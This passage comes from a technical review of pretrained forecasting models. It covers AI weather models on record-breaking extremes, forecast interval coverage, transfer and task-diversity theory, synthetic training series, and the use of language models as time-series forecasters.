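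A pretrained forecaster can also fail when people use its forecasts for another purpose, such as detecting anomalies. The usual method is to flag the points that the model forecasts or reconstructs badly. Zhu, Carpentier and Verbeke (2026), in *When Foundation Models Are One-Liners*, tested five families of pretrained models this way, including Chronos and TimesFM. None did significantly better than either of two rules that each take one line of code, the variance in a moving window and the squared difference between values. Their explanation is that anomalies are not consistently harder to forecast than normal points. For example, a healthy machine starting up may be harder to forecast than a broken sensor that reports the same number all day.

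### AI weather models and broken records

Record-breaking weather is a more direct test of extrapolation, because a record lies outside the range of the training data for that place. AI weather models are more specialised than the forecasters above. They learn from decades of global weather data to predict how the atmosphere will develop. Good physics-based models also exist for this task.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They tested the models on records from 2018 and 2020, meaning values outside the range for the same location and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the period that most of the models trained on. There were 162,751 heat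 records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone, though a single heatwave can produce many heat records at neighbouring locations.

The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES over all days, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the old extreme.

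Scoring models only on days that broke a record can mislead, because a model that forecast a record every day would score very well. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, and found similar results. They also varied the threshold for issuing a warning, and HRES still had fewer false alarms when the models correctly predicted the same share of records.

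In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this comparison was unfair. The three AI models were trained to minimise squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather. If temperatures of 30 and 40 degrees are equally likely and the existing record is 37, the best forecast by squared error is 35. A model trained this way would not forecast a new record, even if its estimate of the odds were perfect.

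This explains the missing records better than the larger errors. If the temperature in the same example does reach 40, the average forecast misses by 5 degrees. A single run drawn from the same odds misses by either 0 or 10, so its average error is also 5 degrees and its average squared error is larger. For HRES to be more accurate on record days, its forecasts must have used better information about those days or tended to be too hot. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the average of the European Centre's ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, while a run drawn at random from the ensemble should be above it about half the time.

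Their own test avoids the problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. They compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's 50-member physics ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. For heat records three days ahead, the Brier score was 24% lower for WeatherNext 2 and 21% lower for WeatherGen than for the physics ensemble. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none). Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

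A standard statistical adjustment, fitted on forecasts from earlier years, corrected much of the physics ensemble's deficit. It cut the ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16%, but the AI models still had better Brier scores. The result also depends on which temperatures are treated as true. Two standard reconstructions of the 2022 weather contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, and only 317,268 are in both. The AI models' advantage was clear on the second reconstruction but inconsistent on the first. The AI models also did better when judged against weather station measurements, which neither model had trained on directly, but about half the records at those stations were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles.

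Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one variable, so their work doesn't address Zhang's results for cold and wind, and no similar study has. Their findings make it unlikely that AI models in general are unable to forecast temperatures beyond those seen in the past, but they say the results don't rule out problems with extrapolation.

A local record may also be less novel than it looks. In April 2024, a storm brought about 60 mm of rain to the Dubai area in 12 hours, nearly twice the area's highest amount in the training data. GraphCast forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that similar storms elsewhere in the northern hemisphere had brought as much rain or more. They then capped the rain from those other storms at 30 mm in the data, left Dubai's own history unchanged, and trained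 GraphCast further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure well.

This is good evidence that GraphCast had applied what it learned in one place to another, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. They had found something similar in an earlier experiment with another model, FourCastNet. It could not forecast the strongest tropical cyclones when they removed all strong ones from its training data, but it kept some skill in one ocean when they removed them from that ocean alone. How well a model handles an unfamiliar task therefore depends partly on whether its training data contain the same mechanism at the same strength, even in a different setting. Having such an example isn't always enough. GraphCast forecast only 30–60 mm for five storms that each brought more than 90 mm, although its training data included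 a similar storm with 126 mm.

### Confidence under shift

A forecaster that does worse in new conditions is less dangerous if its intervals widen as its errors grow. TimesFM-3's 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, and the interval's coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. If coverage is only 74%, a shop that expects to run short or overstock one time in five will do so about one time in four.

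The evidence on coverage seems contradictory. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that five pretrained forecasters were better calibrated than two baselines and had no general tendency towards overconfidence or underconfidence. But in the January 2026 hold-out test, Moghadasi and Ghaderi reported coverage for six pretrained models on seven groups of series, and 41 of the 42 figures were below 80%. Theta's coverage was above 80% in every group.

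Averaging may explain part of the difference, because a model with no overall tendency can still be badly wrong on particular data. In the simulation, TimesFM-3's coverage averaged 81% over the 36 combinations but ranged from 58% to 92%. Its results in different tests show that the kind of data also matters.

| Test of TimesFM-3 | Horizon | Coverage of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated series, main test | Steps 1–12 | 81% |
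| Simulated series, longer horizon | Steps 25–48 | 76% |
| M4 monthly series | 18 steps | 77% |
| January 2026 hold-out, seven groups | 8–48 steps | 69–79% |

Most simulated series follow one rule throughout, so past variation is a good guide to future errors. Holidays, policy changes and other events affect real series, and the history may not include them. According to Ebrahim and colleagues, Adler's team used six public data sets, some of which may have been in the models' training data. If so, the intervals could look more reliable on those data sets than they would on new data.

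The January test has its own weakness, because every forecast started on the same day. The 46 Danish electricity series cover the same 48 hours from New Year's Day, so one unusual holiday could push many of them outside their forecast intervals at once. Automatic ARIMA's coverage was also low on those series, at 74%, which suggests those hours were hard to predict. But on Wikipedia page views, ARIMA covered 91–96% of outcomes and the pretrained models covered 70–82%, so unusual days can't fully explain the pretrained models' low coverage.

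Long horizons are another source of overconfidence. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas forecast vehicle counts at a road junction second by second. At 10 steps, the intervals of TimesFM and Moirai 2 had close to the correct coverage. At 1,800 steps, 93% of outcomes fell outside TimesFM's 80% interval and 76% fell outside Moirai 2's, while the coverage of Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within 6 percentage points of the correct rate. But the January test used at most 48 steps, and Chronos-2 still covered only 65–76% of outcomes. Repeating that test from many starting dates would show whether the models are generally overconfident on new data or the start of the year was unusual. Until then, it is prudent to expect an 80% interval to cover somewhat less than 80% of outcomes on recent real data.

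An interval can achieve high coverage by being too wide to be useful. After the artificial jumps in level, the classical methods' 80% intervals covered 97% or more of outcomes because the jumps inflated their noise estimates. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and covered 83–89%.

### How the failures show in practice

Users can spot some failures before the outcomes are known. If a series has been flat for a year and the forecast ends far below it, or if the forecast extends a recent fall to values the series has never taken, the user should look for a reason outside the data to expect such a drop. Ebrahim and colleagues advise checking long forecasts from these models against the recent level. Running the same model with and without covariates also helps show whether it uses them. If the forecast hardly changes when expected demand doubles, the model is probably not using that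 information.

Other failures appear only in a record of past forecasts. The clearest sign that a pretrained forecaster doesn't suit the data is that it does worse than seasonal naive, and checking this takes almost no computing time. If the model trails a fitted method and the gap stays the same as the history grows, this suggests that the data contain a pattern the model can't pick up from context. When a model lacks information it needs to forecast electricity prices or similar series, it makes large errors on days when something outside the series changed, such as a power station closing.

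For extremes, users can compare how often the forecasts and the outcomes exceed the old record, counting over all days. With an ensemble, they can also count the outcomes that fall beyond every member's forecast. In anomaly detection, a small forecast error during a known fault is a sign of a problem.

Overconfidence takes longer to establish. If a model's 80% intervals really do contain 80% of outcomes, the share observed over 100 independent forecasts has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a result of 74% could easily be chance. It takes about 180 forecasts for a gap of 6 points to reach two standard errors, and more if many of them share a date. Coverage should be measured separately for short and long horizons, because good coverage at the next step can hide very poor coverage later.

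## Predicting transfer from the training data

Most of the warning signs in the previous section appear only after a model has made forecasts, and many also require the actual outcomes. Someone choosing a model for an unfamiliar task would like to know earlier, from its training data, whether it is likely to succeed. One possible predictor is likeness, which means whether the training data contain tasks similar to the new one. The other is task diversity, which means how many different tasks the data contain and how much those tasks differ. The two can favour different models. For forecasting hospital admissions, likeness favours a model trained on a million series from other hospitals, while diversity favours one trained on a million series of every kind.

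### What likeness can guarantee

The best-known theoretical result is about likeness. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) consider a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers, learns from a source domain $S$ and then works in a target domain $T$. A domain is a distribution of inputs together with the rule that gives the right answer for each input. For every classifier $h$ in the class that training can choose from, they prove that

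$$
\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda
$$

Here $\epsilon_T(h)$ is the share of wrong answers in the target domain, the quantity we want to predict, and $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the share of wrong answers in the source domain.

The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how different the inputs in the two domains are, as far as this class of classifiers can distinguish them. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of the inputs in each domain, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares over all possible pairs of classifiers. If the pair with the largest gap disagrees on 5% of book reviews and 30% of reviews of kitchen goods, half the divergence is 0.25. Estimating the divergence requires inputs from both domains but no labels.

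The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of errors that a single classifier can achieve on the two domains. If this sum is large, we can't expect training on the source domain to produce a good classifier for the target.

The savings balance and the dam from the first section show why the bound needs $\lambda$. Suppose the question is whether the level will be higher next week, and the two kinds of series have identical histories. The divergence is zero because the inputs are the same. But any answer that is right for the savings balance is wrong for the full dam, so $\lambda$ is 1. With $\lambda$ included, the bound correctly allows a classifier that never errs on savings balances to be wrong about every dam.

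The bound is rarely useful for a large model. The divergence depends on the worst pair of classifiers, and a flexible network can represent two functions that agree on almost every source input and disagree on almost every target input. Half the divergence is then close to 1, so the bound only limits the error to at most 100%.

Estimating the divergence from samples adds a penalty to the error bound, and this penalty grows with the flexibility of the model class. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory with Amazon product reviews, using a linear classifier with 1,600 features and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per domain. With 5,000 reviews per domain and 95% confidence, their formula gives a penalty of about 9.7, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. They say their data are "much too small" for a meaningful number. Reducing the penalty to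 0.05 would take about 420 million reviews from each domain, even for this simple classifier.

Estimating $\lambda$ is a separate problem because it requires correct answers from the target domain, and anyone with enough of those could train a model on that domain directly.

The theory is more useful for ranking source domains. The researchers trained a classifier to tell reviews of one product type from reviews of another, and used its accuracy to measure the distance between them. Sentiment classifiers trained on more distant domains made more errors on clothing reviews. But for books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, so it was useless as an estimate of the error rate. The theory also has a counterpart to the break-even point. With values close to those of the review data, source reviews stop helping once there are about 3,130 labelled target reviews, however many source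 reviews are available.

In this theory, diversity helps only because a mixture of several sources can resemble the target more closely than any one of them, which tightens the bound. If diversity helped in no other way, it would not help on a task unlike everything in the mixture.

### Measuring both in forecasting data

Ehrig, Sonnleitner and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of data set similarity and diversity on transfer learning success*, compared similarity and diversity directly. They trained the neural forecaster DeepAR on each of five collections of weekly data, ranging from Walmart sales to exchange rates, and once on all five together. They applied the six models to solar power, road traffic, Wikipedia page views and the sales of two wholesalers. They described every series by statistical features such as trend and autocorrelation. They measured similarity by the typical distance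 between the features of the training and target series, and diversity by the variance of the features within the training collection.

Models trained on more diverse data tended to have lower error on all five targets, but only one of the five slopes was statistically significant, and each was estimated from a handful of models. Models whose training data more closely resembled the target tended to have less bias, meaning their forecasts were less consistently too high or too low.

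The model trained on 359 varied series from the M4 competition was more accurate than the one trained on 30,490 Walmart series for four of the five targets, although it had about a ninth as much data. The exception was one of the wholesalers, whose sales may resemble a retailer's. These results are consistent with diverse training data helping in general, and with similarity between the training data and the target helping in that one case.

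A third model, trained on only eight exchange-rate series, tied with the M4 model on solar power and traffic. Whether similarity between the training and test data explains this depends on how similarity is measured. Ehrig and colleagues used two sets of features, and exchange rates were the closest single collection to the traffic data by one set and the most distant by the other. Simple features also failed to predict the break-even groups in Jerome and Simon's study, so a similarity score based on them deserves little trust for now.

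The training collections in this experiment also differed greatly in size. *Panda* (2025), which introduces a pretrained forecaster for chaotic systems, controls for size by comparing eight training sets with the same total number of time points. The sets drew on up to 20,000 artificial systems, and those with more systems had fewer runs of each. As the number of systems rose, the error fell on about 9,300 systems the models had not trained on, so variety helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. But the test systems, like the training systems, were systems of differential equations, so we can't infer from this result how such a model would forecast shop sales.

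### A threshold in task diversity

To test whether diversity helps beyond the range of the training tasks, researchers need a space of tasks with known boundaries. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) built one from linear functions. Each task is a list of ten weights, $w$, and the answer to an input $x$ is the weighted sum $y = w \cdot x$. A transformer receives up to 50 inputs, with the answers to all but the last, and must predict the last answer. Its parameters stay fixed, so it has to work out $w$ from the examples in its context.

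Every $w$ has length 1, so each task is a direction, or a point on a sphere. The researchers trained twelve transformers, each on tasks within an angle $\phi$ of one central direction. They increased $\phi$ from 15° to 180°, where the training tasks cover the whole sphere. They then tested each transformer on tasks at every angle from the central direction.

Below about 120°, the transformers did well on new tasks inside their training range and worse outside it. Above that, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks in the opposite direction from the centre. Adding noise to the answers raised the threshold to about 135°.

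The training range is wider than these angles make it sound. In ten dimensions, directions within 120° of the centre make up about 94% of the sphere, and those within 135° make up more than 99%.

The transformers above the threshold had therefore trained on most of the task space. Still, the threshold stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where that range covers only 75% of the sphere, and the most distant test tasks were at least 55° from any training task.

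An ideal Bayesian forecaster with the same training tasks as its prior would fail on those distant tasks. A task outside the training range has zero prior weight, and no amount of evidence can raise it. Given plenty of examples, the forecaster can at best choose the nearest training task. If the training range extends 120° on each side of its centre and the true task lies opposite the centre, the nearest training task is 60° away. The forecaster's expected squared error is then $2 - 2\cos 60° = 1$, the same as for answering zero every time.

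The transformers succeeded there because they had not learned the ideal solution for their training data. Above the threshold, they performed much like ordinary least squares, a standard method that estimates $w$ from the examples without favouring any direction. Narrowly trained transformers beat least squares on familiar tasks when they had few examples, because training had already roughly narrowed down the likely directions of $w$, but they failed on other tasks.

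The number of tasks mattered as well as their spread. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 transformers on between 4 and 2,048 distinct tasks. Transformers trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the training range. Those trained on many similar tasks succeeded only inside that range, and only those trained on many widely spread tasks also succeeded outside it.

A threshold like this could produce a capability surprise. Suppose a developer widens the training range from 105° to 135° and tests only on familiar tasks. The scores barely change because both models do well on those tasks, but only the 135° model also works on the far side of the sphere. Someone could also be unpleasantly surprised if they assume that a narrowly trained model with excellent scores will work everywhere. Testing outside the training range would give some warning, since models trained on 45°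 or more already did better there than the ideal Bayesian forecaster.

The 120° threshold can't be carried over to a commercial model. It comes from small transformers trained on one family of tasks, where the angle between two tasks is a natural measure of their similarity. Nobody has an equivalent measure for legal questions or retail series. Even in toy settings the threshold varied, and was about 60° for one kind of nonlinear task and about 135° for another. Training on a wide range of tasks also doesn't protect against every shift. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs changed, when the form of the function changed, or when the new tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks.

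### Learning from a single table

Evidence from real data comes from models that predict missing entries in tables. Such a model receives rows with known answers as context and predicts the answers for other rows without updating its weights. In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained 88 of these models, each from scratch on a single real table. They tested every model on the same 107 data sets, none of which was used for training.

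Some of these models transferred well. One trained only on a table of handwritten digits could predict California house prices. Another, trained on a table about colleges, performed almost as well as a random forest, a standard method that fits many decision trees to each test set.

The researchers sorted the tables into domains by hand and found that training on a medical table, for example, did not make a model especially good at medical predictions. Tables that worked well for one test set tended to work well for the others, whatever the subject. This suggests that likeness between the training and test data is not the main driver of transfer.

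The best predictor of a table's usefulness was its number of columns, while the number of rows hardly mattered. Each training task is to predict one column from some of the others, so a table with 10 columns allows about 5,000 tasks, and one with 20 columns allows about 10 million.

Shaheen and colleagues separated the effect of tasks from that of columns by keeping each table whole and limiting how many of its tasks the model could train on. The models did barely better than chance with five tasks but did well with tens of thousands. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the rows and columns stayed the same. However, it concerns the number of tasks and is less informative about how different those tasks need to be.

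The pattern partly held for a larger collection of 1,732 tables. Training on only the 607 tables with at least 30 columns reduced the share of variance the model explained on numerical predictions from 0.815 to 0.789. Tables that were poor training data on their own still helped as part of the mixture. Removing redundant or mostly empty columns also helped, which suggests that the quality of the tasks matters too.

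Shaheen and colleagues think these models work by retrieval, finding the rows in the context most similar to the new one and combining their answers. This resembles context parroting, and it would explain why the subject of the training table matters so little. In one test, they asked the models to predict answers for rows that were already in the context with their answers. Models that did better on this test also did better on new data, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation alone doesn't establish that the models use retrieval, because a generally better model might do well at both for other reasons.

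They also forced the attention layers to compare rows by a simple symmetric similarity. This considerably improved three weak models and made almost no difference to strong ones. The researchers argue that a Bayesian account can't explain transfer from a single table to unrelated ones, but allow that models with broader training may do something close to Bayesian inference. They studied only real tables, so their conclusions may not hold for models trained on synthetic data.

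### Training only on synthetic series

Forecasters trained only on artificial series have seen no real domain, so if they forecast real series well, familiarity with the domain can't be necessary. In *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on about a billion series from a simulator, SarSim0. SarSim0 generates series from seasonal ARIMA processes, combines pairs of them so that a daily cycle can vary over the week, and adds irregular noise and bursts.

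The table compares networks with different training data on GIFT-Eval. The figures are quantile scores relative to seasonal naive, so lower is better. KernelSynth and ForecastPFN are older generators of synthetic series.

| Training data | N-BEATS | PatchTST | Chronos (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own training data | 0.815 | 0.587 | – |
| Chronos's original training data | – | – | 0.662 |
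| SarSim0 | 0.602 | 0.573 | 0.608 |
| KernelSynth | 0.686 | 0.702 | 0.688 |
| ForecastPFN | 1.070 | 1.060 | 1.283 |

All three networks had lower errors when trained on SarSim0 data than when trained on real data. The SarSim0-trained networks also beat automatic ARIMA, which scored 0.912, even though the simulator is built on ARIMA processes. On the M-competition and tourism data, which are more regular, automatic ARIMA had the lowest MASE, at 0.843 against 0.869 for the best SarSim0-trained network.

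The choice of simulator mattered far more than the choice of network. In a shorter training run, removing the step that combines two seasonal processes worsened PatchTST's score from 0.576 to 0.647, while removing the noise worsened it only to 0.594. The simulator therefore has to produce the right kinds of variety.

Results from a newer model support the same conclusion. In *TAFSUT*, Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues (2026) built a generator with 24 kinds of process, including sudden regime changes, bursts of events and recurring closures. Their model was the most accurate of the synthetic-only models they compared on both GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. With the same length of history, its MASE was 2.7% lower than that of a synthetic-only Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval and 1.5% lower on fev-bench.

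Si Salem and colleagues then trained the model further on real series, making a separate version for each benchmark so that the training data would not overlap with the benchmark's data. The GIFT-Eval version reached a MASE of 0.669, almost level with TimesFM-3's 0.667, and ranked fourth among 28 models with published weights. The fev-bench version ranked eighth of 24. The leading models now generally combine real and synthetic data.

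It is still unclear which properties of synthetic data help. Si Salem and colleagues compared eleven versions of their generator. The version with the lowest average error across artificial test sets was the worst of the eleven by MASE on their fev-bench sample and the second worst on their GIFT-Eval sample. The differences were only about 1%, but they show that good results across varied simulations don't guarantee good results on real data.

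Simulator designers know that real series have daily and weekly cycles, bursts and long runs of zeros, and they build those patterns in. Oreshkin and colleagues found that many of their artificial series closely resembled real monthly ones, so the results above don't show that diverse training data works without resembling real data. The real series least like the simulator's had abrupt changes of level or isolated spikes and outages, so forecasts of such series are a natural place to look for failures.

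### How both effects can be real

TimesFM's extra advantage on Wikipedia page views is small, so it may not conflict with the table study, where a shared domain gave no advantage. The rank correlation that Moghadasi and Ghaderi report implies that if we picked one page-view series and one series from another domain at random, TimesFM's advantage over Chronos would be larger on the page-view series about 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. An effect of that size would be easy to miss among 88 tables spread over several domains.

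A shared domain may also help transfer less between tables than between time series. Two medical tables can record entirely different quantities. Page-view series share weekly rhythms and a typical way of rising and fading after a news event, and a forecaster can reuse these patterns. Transfer may depend on such shared patterns, and the domain is only a rough guide to them. That would also explain how training on simulated data, with no real sales in it, can prepare a network to forecast real sales.

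The experiment with linear tasks shows how the two effects can coexist. Transformers trained on a wide range of tasks worked on all tasks, while those trained on a narrow range did better on familiar tasks when examples were scarce. Similarly, the diversity of the training data might determine whether a forecaster can handle an unfamiliar series at all, while training on similar series might make up for a short history.

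If so, familiarity should help most on the shortest series. The page-view results don't fit this prediction neatly. TimesFM clearly beat Chronos-2 on daily data but had no lead on monthly data, where histories contain far fewer values. The models' training data differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle whether the prediction is right.

In large training collections, the two explanations are also hard to tell apart, because every added data set makes the collection more diverse and increases the chance that something in it resembles the target. If accuracy improves as the collection grows, either change could be the cause.

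### An experiment to separate them

Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a benchmark that groups its domains by whether they appear in each model's training data. The benchmark would show whether the page-view effect occurs elsewhere, but the models it compares would differ in architecture and training as well as in data.

Training new models would give a clearer answer. Researchers could train four models with the same architecture and number of training values, independently varying whether the data include the target domain and whether the rest come from a few domains or many. Each model would then forecast the same later series from the target domain. Repeating the experiment with different target domains would prevent one unusually easy domain from skewing the result.

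Adding the target domain to already varied training data should make little difference if diversity is enough, but should still help if familiarity has its own effect. If there is a threshold, familiarity should help a lot when the other data are narrow and only a little when they are broad, though locating the threshold would take more than two levels of diversity. Testing with both short and long histories would show whether familiarity makes up for missing context.

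A further version could replace the target domain with series from other domains that have similar cycles, trends and bursts. If these series helped as much, the benefit would come from shared patterns rather than subject matter.

Existing studies have used parts of this design. *Panda* held the amount of data fixed while varying its diversity. In *Feature to Dynamics*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained forecasters only on cloud-computing and traffic data and tested them on electricity, weather and exchange rates, but they varied the architecture rather than the data. Using small networks would limit the compute needed for the full experiment, but researchers would need to repeat it at several sizes before applying the answer to the largest models.

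## Language models used as forecasters

Developers train language models mostly on text, which is far more diverse than any collection of time series but contains little that resembles a long run of shop sales or river levels. If diversity can make up for that difference, a language model should still be able to continue such a series. Of all the tests in forecasting, this comes closest to giving a general-purpose model an unfamiliar task, because nobody built the model to forecast.

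### Writing a series as digits

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues ran an early version of this test on GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-2 in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023). Their method, LLMTime, writes the past values as a string of digits, has the model continue the string without changing its weights, and turns the continuation back into numbers.

The main difficulty is how the model splits up its input. GPT-3 splits 42235630 into three tokens, 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can change the split completely. Gruver and colleagues therefore put a space between digits, which makes each digit its own token. LLaMA-2 already splits numbers into single digits, and adding spaces made its forecasts worse.

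Suppose a bakery sells 200, 240, 320, 400 and 500 loaves on five successive days.

1. Choose a percentile of the history and divide every value by it. The 75th percentile is 400, which gives 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 1.00 and 1.25.
2. Keep a fixed number of decimals, here two, and drop the decimal point. The values become 50, 60, 80, 100 and 125.
3. Put spaces between digits and commas between values: "5 0 , 6 0 , 8 0 , 1 0 0 , 1 2 5 ,".
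4. Let the model continue the string. If it adds "1 4 0 , 1 5 5", reversing the steps gives forecasts of 560 and 620 loaves.
5. Repeat step 4 about 20 times and take the median for each day. The spread of the samples gives the quantiles.

Dividing by a percentile below the maximum leaves some values with an extra digit. This gives the model examples of numbers gaining a digit, so it can forecast values higher than any in the history.

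The model's probabilities for digits also give a probability for every range of sales. Suppose it gives the digits 1, 4 and 0 probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, and the comma after them a probability of 1. The string then has a probability of 0.18. It stands for values from 1.40 to 1.41, or 560 to 564 loaves, so the density there is 0.18/4, or 0.045 per loaf. The forecast doesn't have to be a bell curve. If the bakery sells either 300 or 600 loaves depending on whether a market is open, the forecast can have two peaks.

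Gruver and colleagues tested LLMTime on 29 data sets from three public collections. It ranked first or second on each collection by average absolute error, against methods that included ARIMA and neural networks trained on the data. On the eight series in the Darts collection, it also had the best scores for the whole forecast distribution.

The models may have seen these public series in training, but memory is unlikely to explain all of their results. The prompts contained only digits, without the dates and labels that let language models recall economic figures, and rescaling the values changed the digits. Gruver and colleagues also report good results on series that could not have been in the training data.

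### A preference for simple and repeating patterns

Gruver and colleagues attribute the result to two tendencies that language models acquire from text, one of which is repetition. Given 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, a model with this tendency will continue with 1.0 without doing any arithmetic. Repetition is a nuisance in prose but useful for forecasting a series with a weekly cycle. Induction heads are a plausible mechanism for this tendency.

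The other habit is a preference for simple rules. Infinitely many rules fit the numbers 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4, but the simplest is to add 1.4 each time. To test for this preference, the researchers generated noisy values of $x + \cos x$ and fitted formulas of increasing complexity to the first 70% of them. GPT-3 gave the highest probability to continuations from formulas that balanced a good fit against simplicity. It was less reliable when a series combined several patterns and continuing it required copying and arithmetic at the same time.

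These experiments show the preference only on artificial series, so they don't establish how much of the accuracy on real data comes from it. For strongly seasonal data, repetition alone might explain the accuracy.

### Why GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3

Among models trained only to continue text, those with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also made better forecasts. This trend did not extend to GPT-4, which had a significantly larger error than GPT-3 on the Darts series despite being much better at language tasks.

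Gruver and colleagues give two likely reasons for GPT-4's weaker forecasts. GPT-4 has a different tokenizer, which they could not easily force to split every number into single digits. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 further on human ratings of its answers, which can make a model's probabilities less reliable. LLaMA-2 provides a cleaner test of the second reason because Meta released a chat version and a plain version at every size. Both versions split numbers in the same way, but the chat versions generally forecast worse.

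GPT-4's weakness was also limited to some kinds of series. It did well on artificial patterns and combined several patterns more consistently than GPT-3. Its forecasts were worse on noisy data, where a good forecast has to represent the spread of possible outcomes.

### What removing the language model proved

Other researchers built language models into larger forecasting systems and trained those systems on each data set. In a typical system, a trained layer turns each patch of the history into a vector like those the language model uses for words. The vectors pass through the language model, whose weights are mostly frozen, and another trained layer turns the output into a forecast.

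Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, took three popular systems of this kind, OneFitsAll, Time-LLM and CALF, and changed only the language model component. They removed it in one version and replaced it in two others, with either a single attention layer or a single transformer block, starting from random weights. They trained each version on 13 data sets and measured two kinds of error, for 26 comparisons per system. At least one modified version beat the original in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

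These counts overstate the harm from including a language model, because they compare each original with the best of three alternative versions. If all four versions were equally good, the original would lose 19 or 20 of the 26 comparisons on average, so the result for OneFitsAll is about what chance would produce. When Time-LLM is compared only with the version that had no language model, the published errors are lower without the language model in 16 cases and lower with it in 9, with one tie. The evidence therefore suggests that the language model brings little or no benefit, while the simpler versions cut training and forecasting time by up to a factor of a thousand.

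Further tests also found no benefit from the language model. Replacing its weights with random ones made no difference to accuracy. Shuffling the order of the input values made no appreciable difference either, so the systems can't have been relying on the model's skill with sequences. The language model gave no advantage even when the systems were trained on only 10% of the data, where knowledge from text should have helped most.

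This refutes the claim that pretraining on text made these trained systems accurate on these benchmarks. It doesn't apply to LLMTime, which has no trained layers around the language model. LLMTime couldn't make a forecast without the language model, so all of its skill must come from that model. Tan and colleagues say they don't mean to imply that language models will never be useful for time series, and they write in their code repository that such models "hold great potential" for reasoning about the future from context.

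### The replies to Tan and colleagues

*From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability* (2025) called for a closer look at the experiment's design. It noted that systems with frozen language models still came close to the best results on several benchmarks, though this doesn't show that the language models were responsible.

In the strongest reply, *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026), Qiu, Tong and colleagues argue that a single small data set gives a language model little chance to be useful. They trained systems built around GPT-2 on 55 data sets at once and held out seven others for testing. In one design, they expressed each patch in terms of GPT-2's word vectors before passing it to the frozen language model. The version with pretrained weights had lower error than both the version with random weights and the version with no language model on 6 of the 7 held-out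 data sets. On new parts of ten training data sets, it was best on 6 of 10.

In that design, the comparison with random weights is unfair, because a frozen random network scrambles its input and the trained layers can't undo this. The version with no language model always beat the one with random weights. In a second design, where training could adjust the language model, pretrained weights were best on 5 of the 7 held-out data sets. Some of the benefit may come from the written descriptions of each data set that the systems also received, since a system without the language model can't read them.

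Qiu and colleagues' frozen design also had lower errors than the original Chronos on all seven held-out data sets, and than Moirai on five. But Chronos and Moirai are early pretrained forecasters, and the study doesn't compare its systems with the current leaders.

Some evidence suggests that starting from a language model's weights helps when data are scarce. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (ICML 2025) found that forecasters trained this way kept improving long after those starting from random weights had stopped. This conflicts with Tan and colleagues' small-sample result, but the studies' designs differ in too many ways to say why.

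*STRIDE* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the content of a language model's analysis matters. The researchers trained a small language model to write a short analysis of each series and fed the model's internal state into Chronos-2. This lowered Chronos-2's MASE on GIFT-Eval from 0.698 to 0.674. As a control, they gave the forecaster analyses of the wrong series on five data sets, three of which are in the table.

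| Data set, MASE | Chronos-2 | Fine-tuned, no analysis | Wrong analysis | Right analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power, weekly | 1.012 | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.315 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.047 | 1.045 | 0.832 | 0.721 |
| Cloud operations, 5 minutes | 0.647 | 0.523 | 0.431 | 0.429 |

On the cloud data, the wrong analysis helped as much as the right one, so the gain there can't come from what the analysis contains. On solar power, only the right analysis helped much, and it cut error by more than two thirds. A drop that large means memorisation needs to be ruled out, because the analysis is written for the small model by a large one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have memorised a public series.

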